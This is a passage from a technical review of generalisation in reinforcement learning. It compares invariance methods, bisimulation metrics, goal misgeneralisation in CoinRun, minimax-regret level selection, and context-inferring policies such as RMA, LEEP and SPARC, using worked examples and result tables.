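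*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets, using the same networks, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts. The comparison, called DomainBed, required training 45,900 networks. No method's average accuracy exceeded ERM's by more than one percentage point. With settings chosen using held-out images from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0%, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) 66.0% and the best method 67.2%.

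Their ERM also outperformed earlier published results on four standard datasets, probably because they used a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They leave open the possibility that specialised methods can help. Some of the datasets may leave little room for improvement, and each method assumes a different invariance that nobody can verify in advance.

On a dataset of coloured digits, where the relation between colour and label changes between domains, results depended heavily on how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings. When they used held-out training images to choose, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they used images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could evidently learn to rely less on colour, but choosing settings on held-out training images favoured ones that exploited it. Zero-shot generalisation rules out choosing settings on images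 from the test domain.

Later work has not settled whether learned invariances improve on simpler training. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ordinary training with further tuning outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. By contrast, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports consistent gains over ERM on real images, both for its own method and for Fishr, which makes the variance of the training gradients similar across domains. However, its settings were chosen using test-domain images, and it too found that IRM did poorly on real datasets.

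In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Fishr scored 85.5% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 83.8% and IRM 81.1%. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM had reached 85.7% on the same dataset six years earlier. The two ERM scores differ by 1.9 points, slightly more than Fishr's 1.7-point lead over ERM, so it is hard to credit Fishr's invariance penalty with the gain.

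*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for IRM. IRM and ERM both improved as the training environments became more diverse, but IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group improved more. The results also suggest that invariance methods are least reliable when both the diversity and the amount of data are limited.

### Whether the idea or its approximation fails

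The exact bisimulation distance ignores irrelevant noise, but none of the five methods computes it. They use distances defined for the current policy, which are not guaranteed to ignore the noise if the policy responds to it.

Even an optimal policy does not restore it. Suppose one action earns 0.9 immediately and another earns 1 on the next step, and γ is 0.9. Both have a discounted return of 0.9, so an optimal policy may take the first in front of blue wallpaper and the second in front of red. The immediate rewards then differ by 0.9 and the next ones by 1, so the distance is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. An encoder that matches this distance has to keep the wallpaper's colour.

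Other errors come from the data. The distance should compare expected rewards under the current policy, but most methods compare single sampled rewards from older policies. If the policy earns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability in some state, two rewards sampled from that state differ by 0.5 on average, although the correct difference is 0. The learned model that predicts the next features also adds errors.

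Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, trace DBC's problems to such details: too few constraints on the dynamics model, and feature lengths that become unstable when rewards are rare. If almost every sampled reward is zero, the target distances are also close to zero, and the loss pulls all the features together. DBC-normed includes the paper's limit on feature length. It scored 642 with strong state noise in Luo and colleagues' comparison, against 304 for DBC, so approximation matters. However, it still did much worse than SAC with grey videos.

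*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies two flaws in the policy-based definition itself: it cannot represent some differences between states, and it gives rewards and transitions fixed weights. The paper's new metric compares state-action pairs. Using it in MICo and SimSR raised their returns, which is further evidence that a better metric can help. However, this gain does not show that either the new or the old metric is better than self-prediction with layer normalisation.

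The defenders also argue that the benchmarks are too easy. Grey videos barely hurt SAC, so they leave little room for any method to improve on it. But harder noise has not clearly favoured metric learning either. When Luo and colleagues mixed state and noise with a random matrix, all the methods declined as the noise grew, and DeepMDP and SimSR held up best.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

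A small maze with known hidden states would allow researchers to calculate exact bisimulation distances. They could draw the maze over many backgrounds, some easy to ignore and some hard, and train four encoders with the same network and layer normalisation:

1. The first learns from DeepMDP's prediction losses.
2. The second also learns from estimated bisimulation distances.
3. The third replaces the estimates with exact distances.
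4. The fourth learns to output the true hidden state, which shows how much improvement is possible.

The exact distances and hidden states would be available only in training. Researchers would use held-out training backgrounds to choose the weight of each loss, then compare returns and denoising factors on new backgrounds.

| Result on new backgrounds | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Exact distances help but estimated ones do not | The approximation is at fault |
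| Estimated distances help only with hard backgrounds | The usual benchmarks are too easy |
| Neither kind of distance helps, but the fourth encoder does much better | The bisimulation objective adds little to prediction |
| All four encoders do equally well | The test leaves no room for improvement |

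## Whether training contexts can reveal which features are stable

None of these methods can distinguish a stable feature from an unstable one that never varies in training, and a more accurate distance between situations would not change that. If the coin in a platform game always lies at the right-hand end of the level, an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to fetch the coin or just to run to the right.

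### Observational overfitting

Song and colleagues study a related problem they call observational overfitting, in which a policy relies on parts of the observation that correlate with progress but don't matter to the task, such as the on-screen timer in Sonic. When they mapped which pixels most affected the Sonic policy, the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as the character runs forward.

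To isolate the effect, their experiments keep the dynamics and rewards the same in every level and change only part of the observation:

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the state and θ is the level. The function f gives the shared part of the observation, g_θ gives the level-specific part, and h combines the two, for instance by placing them side by side.

In the linear version, a policy can work out the state from either part. Let ŝ_f and ŝ_g be the two estimates, and let P be the matrix that turns the state into the best action. If there is only one training level, the policy

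a = αPŝ_f + (1 − α)Pŝ_g

is optimal for every α, because both estimates are correct. In a new level g_θ is different, so ŝ_g is wrong and only α = 1 remains optimal. Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version trained from random weights, gradient descent never removes the part that depends on g_θ, so a generalisation gap is unavoidable. In their experiments the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of distracting inputs.

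Training on more levels helps rule out policies that use only the distracting numbers. By default, the state has 100 variables and g_θ produces 1,000 distracting numbers. For such a policy to be optimal, the 1,000 weights behind each component of the action must satisfy 100 equations per level. The policy can therefore be optimal in up to ten levels at once, but generally not in eleven. Adding levels helps only because g_θ changes from level to level.

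### An example with colour and shape

A one-step decision problem shows what happens when an unstable feature changes less. It is adapted from a test in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, in which a network classifies red or green digits. The agent sees a coloured shape, chooses left or right, and earns 1 for a correct choice. The shape indicates the correct choice 75% of the time in every context. The colour does so 90% of the time in one training context, 80% in another and 10% in the test. The table gives the average reward.

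| Policy | Context A | Context B | Both training contexts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Follow the shape | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ordinary training pools the two contexts, so it favours colour even when the policy sees both colour and shape. The two features disagree in 32.5% of the pooled episodes, and colour is right in about 65% of those, so the policy that does best in training always follows colour. That policy does much worse than random guessing in the test. A model should ideally ignore colour and rely on shape, as *Fishr* (2021) notes of the original digits.

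Comparing the contexts reveals the problem, because the reward for following the colour falls from 0.90 to 0.80 while the reward for following the shape stays at 0.75. Comparing only the best actions would not be enough, as with the marker in the maze. The method also needs enough data. With 100 episodes per context, the difference of 0.10 is only twice its standard error. If the colour were right 85.5% and 84.5% of the time in the two contexts, reaching the same ratio would take about 10,000 episodes per context.

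Now suppose the colour is right 85% of the time in both contexts. Pooled training gives the same result as before, but colour is now as constant as shape and more accurate, so every comparison within the training data favours it. Adding more contexts would not help if colour were right 85% of the time in those too. A difference in a feature's accuracy between training contexts is evidence that the feature is unstable, but the lack of a difference does not show that it is stable.

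### How many contexts are enough

When there are several unstable features, some combinations of them may look stable even though each feature varies. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that have the same best predictor in every context. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculated how many contexts the method needs to rule out such combinations. In their model, the correct answer y is +1 or −1. The stable features have mean y·μ_c in every context, while the unstable ones have mean y·μ_e, where μ_e depends on the context. All the features have normally distributed noise, and the method gets unlimited data from each context.

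If the observation is a linear function of the features, the method needs more than d_e sufficiently different training contexts to find the ideal predictor, which uses only the stable features. Here d_e is the number of unstable features. With d_e or fewer contexts, the method's best solution relies on unstable features, and there is even a predictor that uses only unstable features and has a lower training error than the ideal one.

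For example, suppose two unstable features have equal noise. When y is +1, their averages are 3 and 1 in one context and 1 and 3 in another. Their sum averages 4 in both, so it appears perfectly stable. In a third context, where the averages are 2 and 0, the sum averages 2, so it is not stable. No weighting of the two features gives the same non-zero average in all three contexts.

An image may contain thousands of unstable features, so this requirement could be severe. *Invariant Risk Minimization* had already proved a guarantee for the linear case, in which the number of contexts needed grows with the size of the representation. The paper calls this guarantee pessimistic because two contexts were often enough in experiments. Two being enough for the coloured digits agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, since colour is the only unstable feature. But the practical algorithm can still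 fail on the coloured digits. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), it failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature and the digit was unstable.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for non-linear observations, some predictors score almost perfectly on the method's training objective and closely match the ideal predictor in the training contexts, yet behave like ordinarily trained predictors in contexts that are different enough. If the unstable features there indicate the opposite of what they did in training, accuracy is almost zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a predictor, but it does show that a good score on the objective does not guarantee good performance in contexts far from the training ones.

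### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

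Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new contexts but pursues the wrong goal. A failure of capability, such as falling into a pit, is a different problem. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the end. A shortage of levels was probably not the cause, since the agents had learned to handle the obstacles in levels they had never seen.

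In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right succeeded in 55.50%, because it often ran into the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

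Training also did not separate the goal of running right from the goal of reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished them by making the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. However, the part of the network that predicts the return gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The part that chooses actions and the part that predicts the return had therefore learned different unstable features from the same experience.

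Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Even 2% was enough, although it gave agents little incentive to seek the coin. By Armstrong and colleagues' figure, an agent that ignores the coin misses about 41% of randomly placed ones, so with 2% of such levels it loses only about 0.8% of the possible reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

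Such a small change is not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese in the top right corner, then placed the cheese at random within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on the corner location until the region was quite large.

### Which feature the agent learns

When two features predict the reward equally well, the reward cannot determine which one the policy uses. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour rather than the shape.

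Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a similar task, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a given colour and shape, then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The choices were also fairly consistent. When they gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in almost 90% of the remaining pairs.

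Most of these agents had trained on two goals in succession. They continued to favour features of the first goal after training on the second. If the goals shared a feature, that feature became more important, and the second goal's new feature had less influence than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the goals could change an agent's final preferences significantly, even though the training contexts were the same. A designer therefore can't assume that agents will always prefer shape or always prefer colour.

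### Searching for levels that separate the goals

A designer who does not know which features are confounded would not know to move the coin. Minimax regret is one way to find informative levels automatically. Regret is again the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares minimax regret with maximising the average return, the aim of domain randomisation.

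Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces the return, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average return, it may accept this one whenever α ≤ ε, for example when α is 0.5% and ε is 1%. The theorem establishes only that this is possible, and CoinRun agents did learn to fetch the coin when ignoring it would have reduced their reward by less than 1%.

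Minimax regret leaves no such room, because a level in which pursuing the wrong goal lowers return counts in full, however rare it is. A policy that can observe the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has an average return at most ε below optimal in any test drawn from these levels.

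The guarantee holds only if the set of possible training levels includes some that separate the goals and the reward in those levels is correct. Training must also come close to minimax regret, which current methods do not always achieve. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound is weaker, because even the best policy may have some regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games while varying α from 0.001% to 10%. In one, the cheese is usually in a corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, the agent earns reward for opening chests but may learn to collect unnecessary keys. Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game.

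They compared it with the replay method that keeps high-regret levels for training, and with ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to those levels. In the corner game, both methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some versions did so at lower shares. When ACCEL received the exact maximum return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every positive α tested.

That information is rarely available, so the researchers also estimated the best possible return as the highest return any attempt at the level had achieved. This estimate made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation in the key game, because high returns were unlikely to occur by chance in the levels that mattered. If the best possible return is 3 but no attempt has earned more than 1, an agent that earns 1 appears to have no regret, and the level looks useless for training.

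When α was zero, the methods had no separating levels to select, and ACCEL's standard changes could not create any. ACCEL still succeeded if its changes could turn an ordinary level into a separating one. The search depends on what the level generator can produce, so if the generator can never move the coin, the search will not reveal that the agent is ignoring it.

### Prior knowledge and questions to people

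If no available context separates the features, the designer can supply the missing information directly. In the colour-and-shape problem, removing colour gives an average reward of 0.75 in both training and test, even if colour was right 85% of the time in every training context. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a similar result on coloured digits, where invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training but converting the images to greyscale worked perfectly.

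In that experiment each label had two colours, and one version of the test changed only their proportions, from 60:40 to 40:60. If the labels shared no colours, colour identified the label perfectly in both contexts, and no comparison could have shown that it was unstable. But the greyscale result depends on knowing that colour is the unstable feature. If colour were stable, removing it from the colour-and-shape problem would lower the reward from 0.85 to at most 0.75.

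Another response is to detect that several goals fit the training data and ask a person which one is right. Armstrong and colleagues' agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by comparing two images, which gives the agent one bit of information. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that pursued both goals without asking anyone got it in 65.42%.

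These results are clear improvements on 59.13%, but they do not show zero-shot generalisation because the agent explored and trained in the test contexts. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes them hard for others to check.

A readable policy may reveal the ambiguity before any test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method that learns a policy as a decision tree. In a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved, the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task. The agent got stuck in tests where the goal and lava had moved, which confirmed this. It is much harder to inspect a large network that acts on images.

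The person being asked must also know the answer. This is easy in CoinRun, because the designer intended the agent to reach the coin. In the colour-and-shape problem, asking for the correct choice when colour and shape indicate different choices would add little, since the training rewards already cover many such cases. It would be useful to ask instead which relation will persist in the test, but a person can answer that only with knowledge from outside the training data.

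### Why no method works for every environment

Kirk and colleagues' no-free-lunch argument about extrapolation also applies to choosing between features. Suppose that in every training context, colour predicts correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, and that either relation may reverse in the test contexts.

| What reverses in the test | Follow the colour | Follow the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.75 |
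| Colour | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Shape | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The training data are the same in all four cases. If the cases are equally likely, every policy averages 0.50, including policies that combine the two features. Better optimisation or a larger network cannot raise that average.

As with friction, though, a designer often has reason to weight the cases unequally. If the shape determines how an object moves and the colour is only paint, the designer can set aside the two cases in which shape reverses. Following the shape then earns 0.75 in both remaining cases, while following the colour averages 0.50. Following the shape has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that colour reverses is above one in seven.

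## Whether a policy should ignore differences or detect them

Finding the stable features is enough only if the same way of acting is best in every context. This was true of Sonar and colleagues' door experiment, where hooking the handle works whatever the friction of the hinge. It is not true of braking. The distance a car needs to stop is

distance = v² / (2fg)

where v is the speed, f the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second, a car needs about 26 metres on a dry road with a friction of 0.8, and about 204 metres on ice with a friction of 0.1. A policy that always brakes 26 metres before a junction slides through it on ice, and one that always brakes at 204 metres crawls towards it on a dry road.

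Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a test of generalisation should have a single policy that is optimal in all its training and test contexts. New textures in CoinRun satisfy this principle, because repainting a wall does not change when to jump. Hidden changes in physics usually violate it. On many simulated robots, the policy observes only the positions and velocities of the joints, so the same observation can occur under strong and weak gravity, which require different actions. Image classification avoids this problem, because one function can in principle give every picture its correct label.

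*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ. A policy that cannot observe the context and picks action 1 with probability p has an expected reward of p in one context and 1 − p in the other, so its average across the two is one half for any p. But an agent that remembers its first action and reward can work out the context. Over a ten-step episode, it would average a total reward of 9.5, compared with 5 without memory.

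Irpan and Song conclude that the policy should receive all the information it needs to choose the best action. The designer can add the context to the input, or supply past observations and actions from which the policy can infer it. With the second option, the policy in Biedenkapp's example still has to guess its first action. An invariant representation would do harm here, because if the encoder learned to remove information about friction, the policy could not choose the right braking point.

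### Inferring the context while walking

Kirk and colleagues count adaptation within an episode as a way of handling differences. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed an influential method of this kind, Rapid Motor Adaptation, for a four-legged robot that walks without a camera. When the policy commands a joint to move, the actual movement depends on the ground, the load and the motors, so recent movements contain information about all three. The method has three stages:

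1. In a simulator with randomised parameters, an encoder μ compresses the true parameters e into eight numbers, z. There are 17 parameters, including the payload, the friction and the strength of each motor. The policy chooses its action from z, the robot's state x and the previous action, so z = μ(e) and a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z). Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
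2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is its estimate. The simulator provides the correct z.
3. On the real robot, the module updates ẑ ten times a second and the policy chooses actions a hundred times a second. No weights change.

During the second stage, the robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the module learns from stumbles as well as smooth walking. If the robot used the true z instead, the data would contain few of the situations that follow a wrong estimate.

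The module does not have to recover the parameters. For instance, weak motors and a heavy load might produce similar movements, but the policy need not tell them apart if they require the same response. The table shows the simulated robot's success rate, averaged over three trained policies with 1,000 episodes each.

| Policy | Information about the context | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 62.4% |
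| System identification | Estimates of the parameters e | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | None | 52.1% |
| RMA | Estimate of z | 73.5% |
| RMA's policy with the true z | Exact z | 76.2% |

RMA gained 11.1 points over domain randomisation, about 80% of the gain from using the exact z. Without the module, its policy did worse than domain randomisation, so a policy that has learned to rely on information about the context can perform poorly when that information is missing.

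These figures reflect both interpolation and mild extrapolation. Friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 in training and from 0.04 to 6 in the test, and the heaviest payload rose from 6 to 7 kg. The test also redrew the parameters about once a second instead of once per episode, which favours methods that adapt quickly.

The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, and it succeeded in 70% of trials on a flight of steps. Its training had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. It also had a high success rate when carrying 12 kg, which is equal to its own weight and twice the heaviest load in training. When it stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, two of the numbers in ẑ changed and did not return to their earlier values while the surface was slippery, which suggests that the module had detected the change in surface.

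The real robot performed substantially worse with the module switched off. Kumar and colleagues did not run the domain randomisation policy on the robot, to avoid damaging the hardware, so they compared the two approaches directly only in simulation. Each indoor test had at most five trials per method.

### Why limited training creates uncertainty

An agent can be uncertain even when its observation contains everything it needs, unlike the walking robot, which cannot observe friction. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that shows their enclosure, or look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it would misread more than 5% of new maps, looking through the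 windows would be better, but the robot can't learn this from the training reward.

Let D be the experience from training and P(M | D) the probability that the true environment is M, given that experience. The expected test return of a policy is then

J(π) = E_{M∼P(M | D)} [J_M(π)]

where J_M(π) is its return in environment M. This is the same return the policy would get if every episode took place in one of the possible environments, drawn at random without telling the agent which. A Markov decision process in which the agent cannot observe the whole state is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one an epistemic POMDP, because what the agent lacks is knowledge rather than a sensor. The equation assumes that the probabilities assigned to environments before training were appropriate.

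When an agent does not know which environment it is in, its best policy may not be the best one for any of the possible environments. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and two levers. The first lever earns 1 in the first environment and loses 2 in the second, the second lever does the reverse, and doing nothing earns 0. Pulling either lever without knowing the environment earns −0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should do nothing, even though one of the levers would earn more in each environment.

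A guessing task illustrates the value of memory. An agent has to label a picture and can keep guessing until it is right. Based on its training, it should assign a probability of 0.64 to the picture being a shirt and 0.36 to it being a coat.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong | 1.36 guesses on average |
| Guess at random, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.96 guesses on average |
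| Always guess "shirt" | Never succeeds in 36% of cases |

The first figure is 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 2. For the second, let q be the probability of guessing "shirt" each time. The agent needs 1/q guesses on average if the picture is a shirt and 1/(1 − q) if it is a coat, which gives

0.64/q + 0.36/(1 − q)

The average number of guesses is lowest when the two guessing probabilities are in proportion to the square roots of the beliefs, 0.8 to 0.6. Then q is about 0.57 and the average is (0.8 + 0.6)² = 1.96. Guessing in proportion to the beliefs themselves would take 2 guesses on average.

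Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, to identify clothing in 10,000 pictures, with a penalty for each wrong guess. On a new picture, DQN either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same mistake. Two other versions performed equally well in training but did better in the test. One guessed at random after its first error, and the other worked by elimination.

This helps explain why memory and random actions improve generalisation in some experiments. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation. Suppose a branching maze is ten forks deep, with an exit at either the far left or the far right, and reaching a wrong end returns the agent to the start. A policy without memory should choose at random at the first fork and then keep to that side, which reaches the exit on half its attempts. If an entropy bonus makes it take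 a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other nine forks, it reaches the exit on only 19% of attempts.

### A policy that hedges where its copies disagree

Calculating P(M | D) is impractical for a game played from images. LEEP, the method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, approximates it with several policies:

1. It draws several overlapping sets of levels from the training levels, sampling with replacement. Each set stands for one environment that fits the training experience.
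2. It trains one policy on each set with PPO.
3. It combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling these numbers to add up to 1.
4. During training, each policy also pays a penalty, α × D_KL(πᵢ ‖ π), for differing from the combined policy π.

For example, suppose one policy jumps with probability 0.9 and otherwise walks, while another jumps with probability 0.2. The highest probabilities are 0.9 for jumping and 0.8 for walking, so the combined policy jumps with probability 0.53. If both policies jumped with probability 0.9, so would the combined one. The method therefore adds randomness mainly where policies trained on different levels disagree. But the combined policy has no memory, so unlike the best strategy in the guessing task, it cannot rule out an action that has just failed.

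Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels and five runs. Its test return was significantly higher than PPO's in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. LEEP also had a smaller generalisation gap in all four games. This did not come from worse training, because its training return was at least as high as PPO's. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell below that of its untrained, random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

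Combining several policies accounts for only part of the gain. In Maze, an ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, as did a version that averaged the probabilities instead of taking the highest. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested only a quarter of the games in the suite, choosing ones in which earlier work had found large gaps.

### Contexts that require opposite actions

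When one policy can be ideal in all contexts, as in Procgen, hedging is a response to incomplete learning. In other problems, a policy needs memory or information about the context to do well. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a set of such tasks in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. In some, the context determines whether a motor command pushes a robot forwards or backwards. If the right command is +1 in one context and −1 in the other, a compromise of 0 leaves the robot where it is.

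DMA*-SH feeds recent states and actions to an encoder that summarises the context in eight numbers. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for other networks, turns this summary into a few weights shared by the policy, the value function and a model of the dynamics. The encoder and hypernetwork learn only by predicting how the state will change, not from reward. Generating weights from the context makes it easy to multiply a command by +1 or −1, whereas a network that receives the context as another input has to construct that multiplication indirectly.

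Benad and colleagues call contexts overlapping if a single policy can do well in all of them while ignoring context, and non-overlapping otherwise. The agents trained on 20 contexts per task, with ten runs. The lowest and highest returns in each task set the scale for the scores.

| Method | Context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Ignored | 0.71 | 0.41 |
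| Context added to the input | Given | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Amago, an agent with memory | Inferred | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DMA*-SH | Inferred | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Detecting the context made a large difference when contexts did not overlap, but little when they did. Amago also handled the non-overlapping contexts, so a hypernetwork is not essential, though Amago has many more parameters than the other methods. Plain domain randomisation was enough in one task with overlapping contexts, in which a two-legged robot walks, and Benad and colleagues suggest that context information can sometimes be a hindrance. Biedenkapp similarly warns that adding the context to the input does not reliably help, because it affects learning and may require very different training settings.

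The scores in the table combine results from training, interpolation and extrapolation contexts. On held-out contexts, DMA*-SH outperformed domain randomisation by 58.1% on average. But a motor has only two possible directions, and the agents presumably trained on both. If so, extrapolation involved new values of the second parameter, such as the robot's mass, rather than a new motor direction.

### Known context and unfamiliar cars

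In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) ranked about 500 cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual their mass, size, weight distribution and other properties were. They trained policies on the most ordinary 80% and used the remaining 100 or so as unfamiliar test contexts.

SPARC resembles RMA but trains both stages simultaneously. One policy receives the true context and keeps improving while a second learns to infer the first policy's summary of that context from recent driving. Training them together removes the need to choose a finished version of the first policy before training the second. The second policy also drives during training, so the data includes its own mistakes.

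The table gives lap times divided by those of the game's built-in driver, averaged over three runs. Lower is better, and an unfinished lap counts as 2.

| Policy | Grand Valley, ordinary | Grand Valley, unusual | Nürburgring, ordinary | Nürburgring, unusual | Catalunya, ordinary | Catalunya, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 0.993 | 1.064 | 1.020 | 1.175 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
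| Observation and history | 0.990 | 1.083 | 0.998 | 1.120 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| RMA | 1.005 | 1.056 | 1.109 | 1.300 | 0.945 | 0.967 |
| SPARC | 1.000 | 1.049 | 1.025 | 1.120 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| True context | 0.988 | 1.135 | 0.980 | 1.118 | 0.928 | 1.135 |

The policy with the true context was the fastest in ordinary cars on all three tracks, but the slowest in unusual cars on two of them. Giving a policy the true context does not ensure that it will extrapolate, because the network must still respond correctly to values that were absent from training.

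In unusual cars at Grand Valley and the Nürburgring, SPARC did better than the policy that used only the current observation because it finished more laps (98% against 95% at Grand Valley, and 89% against 82% at the Nürburgring). When unfinished laps are excluded, the simpler policy has the better average (1.030 for SPARC against 1.016 at Grand Valley, and 1.011 against 0.992 at the Nürburgring). This comparison is somewhat unfair to SPARC, since the additional cars it got round the track were probably difficult ones. On the short Catalunya track, both policies finished in every car and the simpler one was faster.

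A more controlled test used one car and varied its power and mass. Training covered 75% to 125% of the normal values, and testing covered 50% to 150%. Outside the training range, SPARC finished laps at 99.9% of the settings and the simpler policy at 98.8%, with average time ratios of 0.991 and 1.013. In tests with three simulated robots in unfamiliar winds, SPARC clearly beat the policy without context on one robot, with a return of 10,018 against 5,725. The differences on the other two were small compared with the variation between runs.

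Inferring the context from how the car has moved can also capture changes that a list of known parameters omits. After the game's developers changed its physics, the policy given the true context failed to finish with about 10% of the unusual cars, while SPARC, which infers the context, failed with fewer than 5%. The list described only the car, so it could not reflect the new physics.

### When the inference is wrong

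The network that infers the context can also fail in contexts unlike those in training. At the Nürburgring, RMA finished with 78% of the unusual cars, fewer than the policy that did not infer the context. Benad and colleagues note that a small error can select the wrong mode and make behaviour unstable. Their own method uses a learned model of the dynamics to estimate the context, so errors in that model carry over into the estimate.

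The earlier example of the walking robot shows how accurate the inference has to be. The fast gait has a return of 10 on a dry floor and 0 on ice, the slow gait has 6 and 5, and 5% of floors are icy. If the robot identifies the floor correctly with probability p and picks the better gait for it, its average return is

0.95 × (10p + 6(1 − p)) + 0.05 × 5p = 5.7 + 4.05p

Always using the fast gait gives an average return of 9.5, so adaptation improves on it only if p is above about 94%. Even perfect identification would raise the average only to 9.75. Always using the slow gait guarantees a return of 5 on ice, which an adaptive policy matches only if it never mistakes ice for a dry floor.

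Mesbah and Wu suggest watching for errors in a world model's predictions as a possible way to detect an unfamiliar context. But in their maze, errors also grew when only the room changed, so a detector based on them could signal new rules when there were none. A simple readout fitted to a model's internal features in one room also did not always work in another. Their experiments tested whether a model can be reused without further training. They did not test whether an agent can infer its context, but doing so from learned features could be difficult for the same reason.

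Inference also takes time and needs informative experience. In the half second of history that RMA uses, the car in the braking example travels ten metres. Driving at a steady speed reveals little about how well the tyres would grip, so the car has to test its brakes well before the junction. An agent can guess again after a wrong guess about a picture, but if a mistake ends the episode, the agent cannot learn from it within that episode.

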